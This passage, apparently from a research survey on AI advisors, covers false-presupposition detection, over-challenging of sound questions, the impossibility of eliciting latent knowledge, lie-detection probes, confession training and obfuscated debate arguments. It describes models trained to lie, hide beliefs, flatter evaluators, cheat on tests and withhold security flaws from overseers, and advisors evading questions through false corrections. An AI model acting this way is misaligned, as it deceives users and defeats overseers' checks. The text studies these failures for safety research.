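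A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored 0.69 to 0.73, so the models carry a little information about faulty questions that their replies don't show. On another set of questions, SelfAware, probes scored 0.97 or more, but a classifier that used only which words each question contained reached 0.87. The faulty questions in that set were evidently worded differently from the sound ones, so it is a poor guide to questions like the pharmacologist's.

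Wagner then told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model had explicitly challenged none of the 120 false presuppositions in this part of the study. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. In one reply, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance at telling the two apart, challenging 76% of the false presuppositions and 78% of the sound questions.

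When Wagner gave Llama the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious, Llama challenged 42% of the false presuppositions and 14% of the sound questions. This is a much better ratio, but the model now missed more than half of the false presuppositions.

### What it costs to doubt every question

Whether such checking is worthwhile depends on how many questions are faulty. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and judged that about 13 rested on a false presupposition. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be from 8% to 21%. Many tests contain a far higher share of faulty questions, and some contain only faulty ones.

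Suppose 1,000 people put questions to Llama-3.1-8B, and 130 of the questions have false presuppositions. Applying Wagner's rates gives:

| Instruction to the model | False presuppositions challenged (of 130) | Sound questions wrongly challenged (of 870) | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0 | 0 | No challenges |
| Check every question | 96 | 496 | 16% |
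| Check only what the probe flags | 55 | 122 | 31% |

A model that checks every question catches about three-quarters of the false presuppositions, but five out of six of its challenges are mistaken, because it wrongly challenges 57% of sound questions and these far outnumber faulty ones. If a missed presupposition and a mistaken challenge did equal harm, checking every question would reduce total harm only if more than 43% of questions were faulty. With the probe, that threshold would be 25%.

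The two errors may not be equally harmful. At 13%, checking everything is worthwhile if a missed presupposition is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken challenge. With the probe, it only has to be a little over twice as bad. Someone deciding on a treatment might well accept that trade-off. But the calculation favors the model, because it counts every challenge to a false presupposition as a success. An automatic comparison with the known corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's challenges, or about 51 of the 96. The real number is probably higher, because the comparison misses some good corrections that are worded differently.

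Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with methods designed to handle false presuppositions. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of questions. A method that did better on questions with false presuppositions almost always did worse on sound ones. When they weighted the scores so that questions with false presuppositions counted for 13% of the total, asking the model the question directly beat every method.

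Many of these methods extract a question's presuppositions, check each one, and write a reply. To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues supplied the correct presuppositions and tested only the checking. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. With its reasoning mode on, it accepted only 21% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it accepted 76% of the true presuppositions, while the smaller models all accepted fewer than half.

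The checkers tended to reject whatever they could not confirm. Kaplan's CO-OP avoided this mistake by replying "I don't know of any linguistics courses", which is true even if the database is incomplete. If a checker finds no record of a trial, that doesn't establish that there was no trial. If the checker reports that there was none when the trial did take place, a pharmacologist who believes the report gives up a true belief and still has no answer to her question.

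These results revive the dispute between Damerau, who thought false presuppositions were too rare to be worth correcting, and Joshi and Kaplan, who replied that one misleading answer can do great damage. Wang and colleagues' weighted score counts a point lost on either kind of question equally, which is close to Damerau's view. They also expect false presuppositions to be more common when people know little about the subject, as patients asking about medicine often do. Most people who consult a superhuman advisor would be in the same position, which would favour more checking.

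### Nonsense, invented names and the wrong method

Newer models do much better on some tests of faulty questions. BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions by Peter Gostev, combines real technical terms in ways that make no sense. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, the 88 model configurations tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Turning on reasoning made the results worse for several families of models. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given.

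All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question, sensible or not, would score 100%. To get full marks, a model must also decline to engage with the question. An independent critique, also called *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scores therefore measure style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that spotted the flaw and then answered the nearest sensible question, as a cooperative advisor might, could lose marks.

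Large differences between models of similar ability suggest that training matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, lower than its predecessor, while Anthropic's scores rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Google's score should not have fallen if noticing nonsense came automatically with greater ability.

Anthropic has also tested its models on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outsider's presentation of the company's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 57%. This order is consistent with ability helping, but the rates don't show how often each model would also reject true premises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no separate test of false premises. It reports that, on factual questions the model must answer from memory, Mythos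 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

It is easier to be sure that a question rests on a false assumption if it asks about something invented. Jung and Gonen's *PhantomBench* (2026) makes up plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, then discards any that appear in a huge collection of web text. A model that explains one of these terms is explaining something nobody has written about. But invented names may be too easy a test. In one of Wagner's experiments, Gemma 2 2B was less confident when answering questions about made-up countries, and its answer confidence scored 0.90 at distinguishing them from questions about real ones. The same measure scored about 0.50 on the false presuppositions from Reddit.

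People can also ask a sound question about the wrong thing. Someone who wants to extract data from an XML file may ask how to do it with a regular expression, a search pattern that breaks easily on nested data. The question can have a true direct answer, but a good programmer would recommend an XML parser. Users of online forums call this an XY problem. In Roberts's terms, the question the person typed is part of a poor strategy for answering the question they are pursuing.

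In *XYBench*, Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,115 such requests and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. About 1,700 came from the forums Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, and most of the rest were synthetic. The models identified the misconception in 46% to 63% of the forum questions, while the best human answers did so in 79% to 90%.

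That gap probably makes people look better than they are. The forum threads were eligible only if somebody in them had mentioned an XY problem, so at least one person in each had already suspected the mistake. When the models had to choose between a literal reply and one that redirected the asker, they chose the redirection in 61% to 84% of the forum cases, so they could often recognise the better reply but did not write it. Model size did not help much, since the small Qwen3.5-9B matched GPT-5 at 60% on Stack Overflow.

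Telling the models what the person really wanted made them more likely to recommend the better method, but did not generally bring them up to the human level. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 less likely to identify the misconception in Stack Overflow questions. The pharmacologist can therefore get better advice by stating her purpose, but she may still not learn what was wrong with her question.

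### Asking the user instead

If a question is ambiguous or incomplete, an advisor can ask what the person means. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 to do this partway through its reasoning. They first inserted clarifying questions where a model's reasoning was least certain. They then rewarded the model for right answers, with a bonus if its questions were helpful and few. When they rewarded only helpfulness, it asked too many questions.

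On a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the trained model asked for clarification on 49% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But the trained model answered only 71% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. If both errors count equally, the trained model does better only when at least 42% of the questions are ambiguous. This is the base-rate problem again, in a milder form, because an unnecessary question usually harms the user less than a false correction.

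The training also helped with mathematics problems that lacked a premise needed to solve them. Accuracy rose from 9% to 17% on one set and from 8% to 25% on another when the model could ask a simulated user for the missing information. In a blind comparison, raters preferred the trained model 52% of the time and the original 20% of the time. The raters were eight members of the research group, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the public would prefer.

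A larger experiment measured the burden on users. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about missing details and rewarded it based on how many it recovered. In each of 456 rounds, one of 76 people tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it to either the trained or the original model. The model asked questions until the person no longer wanted to answer, then wrote a prompt for an image generator.

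The trained model's questions improved the generated image almost twice as much as the original model's, as measured by similarity to the photograph. People answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions and answers were longer, totaling 267 words per round instead of 195, but most people would find the tradeoff worthwhile.

However, the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the answers. A clarifying question can only draw out information the asker already has. It helps with "Which policy is best?", because the minister can say whether she cares more about cost or lives, and with "Is A or B the stronger drug?" But if the advisor asks the eighteenth-century chemist which metal he has in mind, he can answer, and his question will still rest on the false assumption that phlogiston exists.

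### When the advisor knows much more than the asker

An advisor that knows more should notice more false presuppositions, because it is less likely to share them, and should wrongly reject fewer true ones. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how far knowledge helps by asking GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B about the positions of German political parties. Some questions were loaded, such as one asking whether voters had discovered that a party wanted to replace the euro, when the party wanted no such thing. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38% of its replies, Llama in 21% and Mistral in 10%.

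They also asked about each position directly, six times. When GPT-4o consistently got a position wrong, it accepted the matching false presupposition every time on 85% of the questions. When it answered correctly all six times, and so presumably knew the facts, it rejected the presupposition every time on only 53%. Knowing the facts made a large difference, but GPT-4o still did not reliably correct the false presupposition on the other 47%.

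Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that the models learned the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the direct questions whose answer was yes and 64% of those whose answer was no. More knowledge would not remove the habit, and training could strengthen it if the people who judge replies share the asker's false belief.

The same figures support the precaution suggested for Gertrude, which is to ask first whether the presupposition is true. GPT-4o denied a false claim 64% of the time when asked whether the claim was true, but only 38% of the time when the question took it for granted. GPT-4o is an old model and the size of the gap may have changed, but the precaution takes little effort.

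When the pharmacologist has not thought to ask about an assumption first, she depends on the advisor to correct it if it is false, and then she has to judge the correction. Anyone can check Llama's correction against a tube of Neosporin and see that it was wrong. But if a superhuman advisor says that her question about a cure rests on a mistaken idea of what the disease is, she may have no way to tell whether it is right. The correction could be extremely valuable, or it could be a way to avoid admitting that compound A failed. An advisor that rejects questions freely will correct more errors, but it will also be able to use rejection as an excuse to avoid any question.

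None of these experiments measured whether people can tell a sound correction from an evasion. A test could use pairs of questions that differ only in whether the presupposition is true, in a field where specialists know the facts and the askers do not. Some advisors would answer as well as they could, while others would be told to reject certain questions with true presuppositions, giving a plausible excuse, or to leave false presuppositions uncorrected. The askers could ask any follow-up questions before judging whether each presupposition was true.

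The experimenters would record how many false presuppositions the advisors missed, how many true ones they rejected, and how often askers were misled in each direction. They would use a realistic share of faulty questions and repeat the test with stronger advisors and less expert askers. If both kinds of advisor error fell, and askers still recognised evasions as the gap in knowledge grew, askers could reasonably leave the correction of faulty questions to the advisor. If askers accepted evasions as readily as corrections, they would still have to correct their own questions even with a more knowledgeable advisor, and they would need an independent way to check the advisor's corrections before acting on them.

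## Can training make an advisor honest about what people cannot check?

The pharmacologist would not need to verify every correction if she knew her advisor always said what it believed. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether training would produce a direct translator of the system's beliefs or a human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee that the system is honest, even if the feedback is never wrong. The proof leaves open several possible ways to train an honest advisor, and experiments have begun to test them.

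### The weather reporter

The proof uses the causal diagrams that Everitt, one of its authors, had earlier applied to question-answering systems. Its main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a report of the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them, and the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. The developers see only the same report. They can reward a correct answer about the measured temperature, but the diagram cannot have an arrow from sunshine to the reward, because they did not observe the sunshine.

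In this framework, a question is the name of a variable and an answer is one of the variable's values. For example, "Sunshine" is a question and "yes" is an answer.

Conditions can change after training. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", but the AI's reward still depends on the real wind, measured at another station. An AI that adapts will stop repeating the gauge's reading and infer the wind from the other two measurements. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable over a set of conditions if it earns the highest expected reward in each of them.

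### Honest mistakes

An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. The other has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but not truthful, though only the second errs because he misjudges his linesmen.

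"Most probable" can be a weak standard. Suppose an advisor gives a 40% chance that only A cures the disease, 35% that only B does and 25% that nothing does. Its honest answer is "only A", even though it thinks that answer is probably false. Friedl and colleagues choose this definition because current AI systems mostly make plain assertions. They mention that a question could also ask for a probability, and Scientist AI would report the 40%.

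Rewarding true answers encourages honesty when someone can check them. If a referee earns a bonus for every call that a video review confirms, he does best by calling what he thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, if a system is capable enough and has the information to settle a question, it is truthful exactly when it is honest. Developers cannot infer from this how the system will answer when nobody can check the answer.

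### What perfect feedback cannot rule out

In the theorem, feedback comes from an evaluator, which may be a person or a program. An evaluation simulator is a system that answers as the evaluator would, and the human simulator is one example. The theorem has three premises:

- The training reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, but does make mistakes under some other conditions.
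- The training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

It follows that the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

To prove this, suppose an AI has to classify programs as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels every training program correctly, but she would miss subtle bugs in harder programs.

1. Compare two goals the AI might acquire, giving the most probable answer and giving the engineer's answer.
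2. The engineer is always right about the training programs, so the same answers serve both goals.
3. On some harder programs she is wrong, and the two goals require different answers.
4. An AI that always pursues the second goal is robustly capable in training. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may therefore produce it.

Errors in the feedback make the problem worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

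The theorem formalizes the argument about the vault. Its result is not very surprising, and it is useful mainly because its premises show where to look for a solution. One premise is that the reward can depend only on what developers observe. If developers could read the system's beliefs, they could reward honesty directly.

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as ruling out any strategy that depends only on behaviour and produces an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem is narrower because it also assumes that the strategy is indifferent between two systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Training that judged only behaviour could still favour honest systems, perhaps because they were simpler, and the theorem would not apply if developers knew this.

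The conclusion is also only that training "may" produce a simulator. That would be true whether it happened in half of all training runs or one in a billion.

Finally, the theorem applies only when the evaluator can make mistakes. A program that checks a factorization by multiplying the factors is never wrong, so answers with certificates like this are exempt. The theorem still covers questions that people can get wrong, where they most need an honest advisor.

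### Every question has an answer

Each variable in the theorem has exactly one value, so every question is sound and none calls for a corrective answer. As in the partition theory of questions, the pharmacologist could not ask for just one compound that works. The eighteenth-century chemist could ask about phlogiston only if the amount of phlogiston were a variable in the world.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge that these assumptions set aside ontology mismatch, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the answerer's model of the world.

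Assuming that questions are clear and use shared concepts makes the developers' task easier, so if training cannot guarantee honesty even then, it cannot guarantee honesty in general. But a training method to which the impossibility theorem did not apply could still fail on ill-posed questions. For example, it might make the chemist's advisor perfectly honest about temperature without settling what the advisor should say about phlogiston.

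### The theorem and the Scientist AI bound

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to Scientist AI, even though it is not meant to be an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to make their predictor dangerous. The two results do not conflict, and the papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

The theorem denies certainty, whereas the bound concerns a probability. A chance of one in 10,000 would satisfy both results.

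The theorem and the bound also concern different failures. A system fails the theorem's test of honesty if it gives one dishonest answer under any conditions. Under the bound, a predictor is dangerous only if its answers, after a safety check, raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, so it could keep giving wrong forecasts of sunshine indefinitely without counting as dangerous.

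Even so, evaluation simulators make the bound harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are with a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that would have to fail in 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make them all. They stress that these numbers are illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. An evaluation simulator's errors would be far from independent, because it answers as people would and could therefore err wherever people underestimate the danger.

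Hardly any predictors would have this habit before training. But training on records of what people said teaches a predictor to model people, which might multiply the share of dangerous predictors and make the bound too high to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the literal reading of a statement instead, but then the training would not be indifferent in the theorem's sense.

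### Reading beliefs from inside a model

Another approach is to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used a method that needed no labels to find patterns that tracked whether statements were true. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in how the released code set the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

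Access to an advisor's internal activity does not remove the ambiguity in the theorem. People usually train a probe on statements whose truth they know, and for those statements "true" and "people would believe it" coincide. The probe may also learn something simpler. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists probes that had learned to detect negation, writing style or how probable the text was. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the example of "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue", which can activate similar neurons although only the second is phrased as a denial.

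At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues first told 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version, for instance, treated its user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

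The table compares three detectors on the two kinds of lie. Accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. The detection score is the measure Wagner used, applied to lies instead of false presuppositions. Guessing gives 0.50 on both measures.

| Detector | Accuracy on prompted lies | Accuracy on trained liars | Detection score on prompted lies | Detection score on trained liars |
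|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detection scores fell less than the accuracies, so some of the failure probably comes from thresholds that no longer suited the trained models. Training also seems to have made some lies harder to detect. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender secret, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, but the other two detectors still did badly.

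A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. That score overstates how well the detector would do elsewhere, because the researchers had removed training examples in which the reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief. An advisor that kept its belief out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models, though the researchers showed this only for prompted lies. On GLM 5.1, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.91. If it misjudged lies and honest replies at the same rate, and one reply in ten were a lie, almost half of the replies it flagged would be honest. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

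Even a perfect lie detector might miss a human simulator. *The Geometry of Lies* relays a warning that a model could deceive people by adopting an ignorant persona, even though no persona would be lying. A human simulator does much the same when it answers as if it had seen only the camera footage.

### Asking one model about another's activity

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in plain language. This makes it a reporter in the sense used for the vault. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activity.

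They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a word but never said it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When a model followed hidden instructions, an oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best methods that only questioned the model.

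In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and the oracles saw only the activity that a person's name produced in the models. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open-weight models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The models could state over 80% of the facts when asked open-ended questions. This comparison somewhat understates the oracles' performance, because the models may not have stored the facts robustly. They did barely better than chance when asked yes/no questions about the same facts.

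These results are some evidence of translation, since a simulator working only from the visible text would not have found the hidden word or the favourite food. But the secrets were simple facts that the experimenters already knew. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate when their answers are uncertain. A pharmacologist who asked one whether her advisor really believed that A cures would get a fluent answer with no sign of how much to trust it.

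*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which also used models that hide a word, found that training an oracle further on the kind of model under suspicion can give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of helping.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to change what training favours. They attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, so that the model can learn which answers please a biased or gullible evaluator. When people use the model, it is given a description of an ideal evaluator, which never appeared in training. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator, but the simulator is then, in effect, told to simulate an evaluator who is always right.

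In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked for articles under the label "unbiased". An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model scored 82.0% before training, so the correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop seen without labels.

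In the second, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was according to the label. Under a new label describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

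This is a promising result for a method that needs few resources, but the test was easier than the pharmacologist's problem. Whenever the label put suggestibility below 1, rejecting a wrong answer was already rewarded more than accepting it, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. Nobody can give the pharmacologist's advisor examples graded by someone who knows which compound cures the disease, so it would have to work out what an ideal evaluator would say about the questions that matter without seeing any such evaluator's judgments on them.

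### Rewarding a separate admission of faults

Confession training aims to reduce a model's incentive to hide what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report on how it behaved. Training rewards the report only for honesty. If the model admits that it cheated on a test or ignored an instruction, it earns more reward for the admission and keeps whatever its main answer earned.

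According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI's researchers tried this on GPT-5 by adding the confession step 25% of the time during ordinary training on tasks. Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers comparing confession to an "anonymous tip line" through which the model can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds. They hypothesize that this will lead to maximally honest confessions.

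The scheme removes an obvious conflict of interest, but someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest. A model could learn to confess only what the judge would otherwise find, which would again be evaluation simulation. Friedl and colleagues distinguish mechanisms such as auctions, which reward people each time they reveal what they know, from training, which has to produce honesty that lasts when no reward follows.

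A confession also answers a different question from the pharmacologist's. She might learn from it that the advisor skipped a statistical check, which would be well worth knowing, but she would not learn whether the advisor believed that A cures the disease.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers need a test in which a model knows more than its overseer and hides it, and in which experimenters can establish that it is doing so. This is hard to arrange because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so test models can tell only lies that someone can already detect in some setting. Many earlier test models may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green could have come to believe it, or could be repeating a phrase without any belief about the sky.

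Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) meet part of this need in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with models that find security flaws in code. They want a test model to withhold a flaw only when it thinks the overseer doesn't know the answer, to resist attempts to draw it out, and to stay better than the overseer at finding flaws. Their strongest model resists these attempts much better than earlier models and keeps the other two properties.

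That setting tests whether people can recover knowledge a model is deliberately hiding. Experimenters could measure how often ordinary training produces a simulator by choosing a subject in which they know the truth but the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. They would train models only on questions the evaluator gets right, then test them on questions she gets wrong. A direct translator that knew the subject would give the true answers, while a simulator would repeat her mistakes. Comparing many training runs would show whether a method reliably favours one over the other, and repeating the comparison with a wider gap in knowledge would show whether it still does.

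If simulators became rarer as the gap grew, the theorem would still hold, but developers would have less reason to worry about it. If simulators stayed common among models with equally good training scores, developers would have to treat indifference as a realistic description of their methods. Even if 300 independent runs produced no simulators, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The test would also be limited to questions that the experimenters could answer.

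Scientist AI needs a separate test, which nobody can run in full until the predictor exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor many times and searching the versions with similar training error for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that finds none would not prove the claim, because it might have missed some.

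## Does splitting a question keep the answer checkable?

Until someone shows that training makes an advisor honest, the pharmacologist has good reason to want an argument she can check piece by piece. Debate should lead her to the faulty piece if the opposing debater can find it. But experiments with human debaters in 2020 showed that a dishonest debater can often hide a fault so well that neither side knows where it is.

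### The flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics puzzles, including the one about the iceberg. People played the debaters and the judges. The judges had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably not solve the puzzle themselves. In each round, the debaters made claims and pursued one disputed claim further. Whoever won the last dispute won the debate.

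The team had already changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, misleading implications and shifting meanings, but none of these changes worked against obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither knows which one. The team could construct such an argument for every physics question it studied.

The method is simple. Suppose A does not cure the disease and a dishonest debater has to defend the claim that it does. It picks a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true, such as that A blocks a certain enzyme, and makes two claims:

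1. A blocks the enzyme.
2. If A blocks the enzyme, it cures the disease.

If A blocks the enzyme, the second claim is false. If it doesn't, the first is false and the second is true, at least as logicians use "if". So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody in the debate can tell which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can only guess which branch leads to the false one. The judge will almost certainly end up looking at a true claim.

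An honest argument can look much the same. Suppose an advisor's argument has 1,000 necessary steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably contains a mistake even though no single step looks wrong. For the pharmacologist to be 95% sure of the whole argument, each step would have to be about 99.995% likely to hold, and few human judgements are that reliable.

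In the dishonest argument, each of the 1,024 claims is also about 99.9% likely to be true, but the chance that they are all true is zero. The claims are not independent, because the debater built the argument so that exactly one would be false. Checking 100 claims at random would miss the false one about 90% of the time. The honest debater can say that the argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that has no flaw.

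Amplification has a similar weakness. Someone who splits a question into subquestions that the copies cannot answer may be unable to tell the result from a good set of answers without going through the whole tree of subquestions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so the experiments do not show how often obfuscation would succeed.

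### Making the author of the argument find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) revises a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. The prover answers the question and argues for its answer. The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
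2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks the subclaim to examine next, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
5. A person judges the last claim.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In every round but the last, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities imply that its previous probability was wrong in the direction the prover named. Suppose the estimator gave "A cures" 80% and the prover called this too high. If the probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, the prover gains 0.2 on average, before weighting. If the prover had said "too low", it would have lost 0.2. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probability, counting as 1 for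 true and 0 for false.

The prover can also get a small initial reward, which is more likely the more the estimator agrees with its answer. Later rounds carry more weight so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human verdict.

The estimator can respond to the argument with 1,024 claims by saying that the conclusion is false, that exactly one of the first two claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. If it continues this way, it gives the last claim a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. A prover that calls this too low gains 1/1,024 in almost every debate and loses 1,023/1,024 in one debate out of 1,024, for an average of zero. A prover that calls it too high also averages zero. The estimator can therefore avoid losing on average without knowing where the flaw is.

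More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The extra computing power needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can split a claim into only a few parts. Because the guarantee is an average over many questions, a wrong answer could still win on a particular one.

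### Arguments that can survive a few errors

An honest prover needs a stable argument. As in doubly-efficient debate, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small errors, but here the limit applies to every split. Starting from the true answers to the subclaims, the following must hold for some modest number ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim's answer changes

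Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. For 99 papers, the figures are:

| What the argument says | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | About 4 | At least 26% |
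| 50 of the 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

The random check covers only the papers that the argument counts as supporting the claim.

Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can attack a true argument that has many delicate steps. Suppose all 1,024 claims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The honest prover now gains 1/1,024 every time, but people would need about a thousand debates to notice the difference, so splitting the argument would save them almost no work. The protocol therefore sets ρ in advance, and a prover whose only argument is more sensitive than ρ allows may lose even though it is right.

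Without stability, the protocol rejects some correct answers but doesn't accept more wrong ones, because an honest estimator can still defend itself with probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. The protocol therefore becomes less useful but no less safe. A prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training should reward it for finding one.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and later joined as co-authors. The correction is encouraging, but the error shows how easily a definition can be wrong, which matters to people who rely on such guarantees.

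Mathematical proofs often fail the condition, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Questions are still difficult when they depend on many unproved judgements, each of which matters. To show that A is safe, for example, the pharmacologist may need to know that none of 200 possible drug interactions is dangerous.

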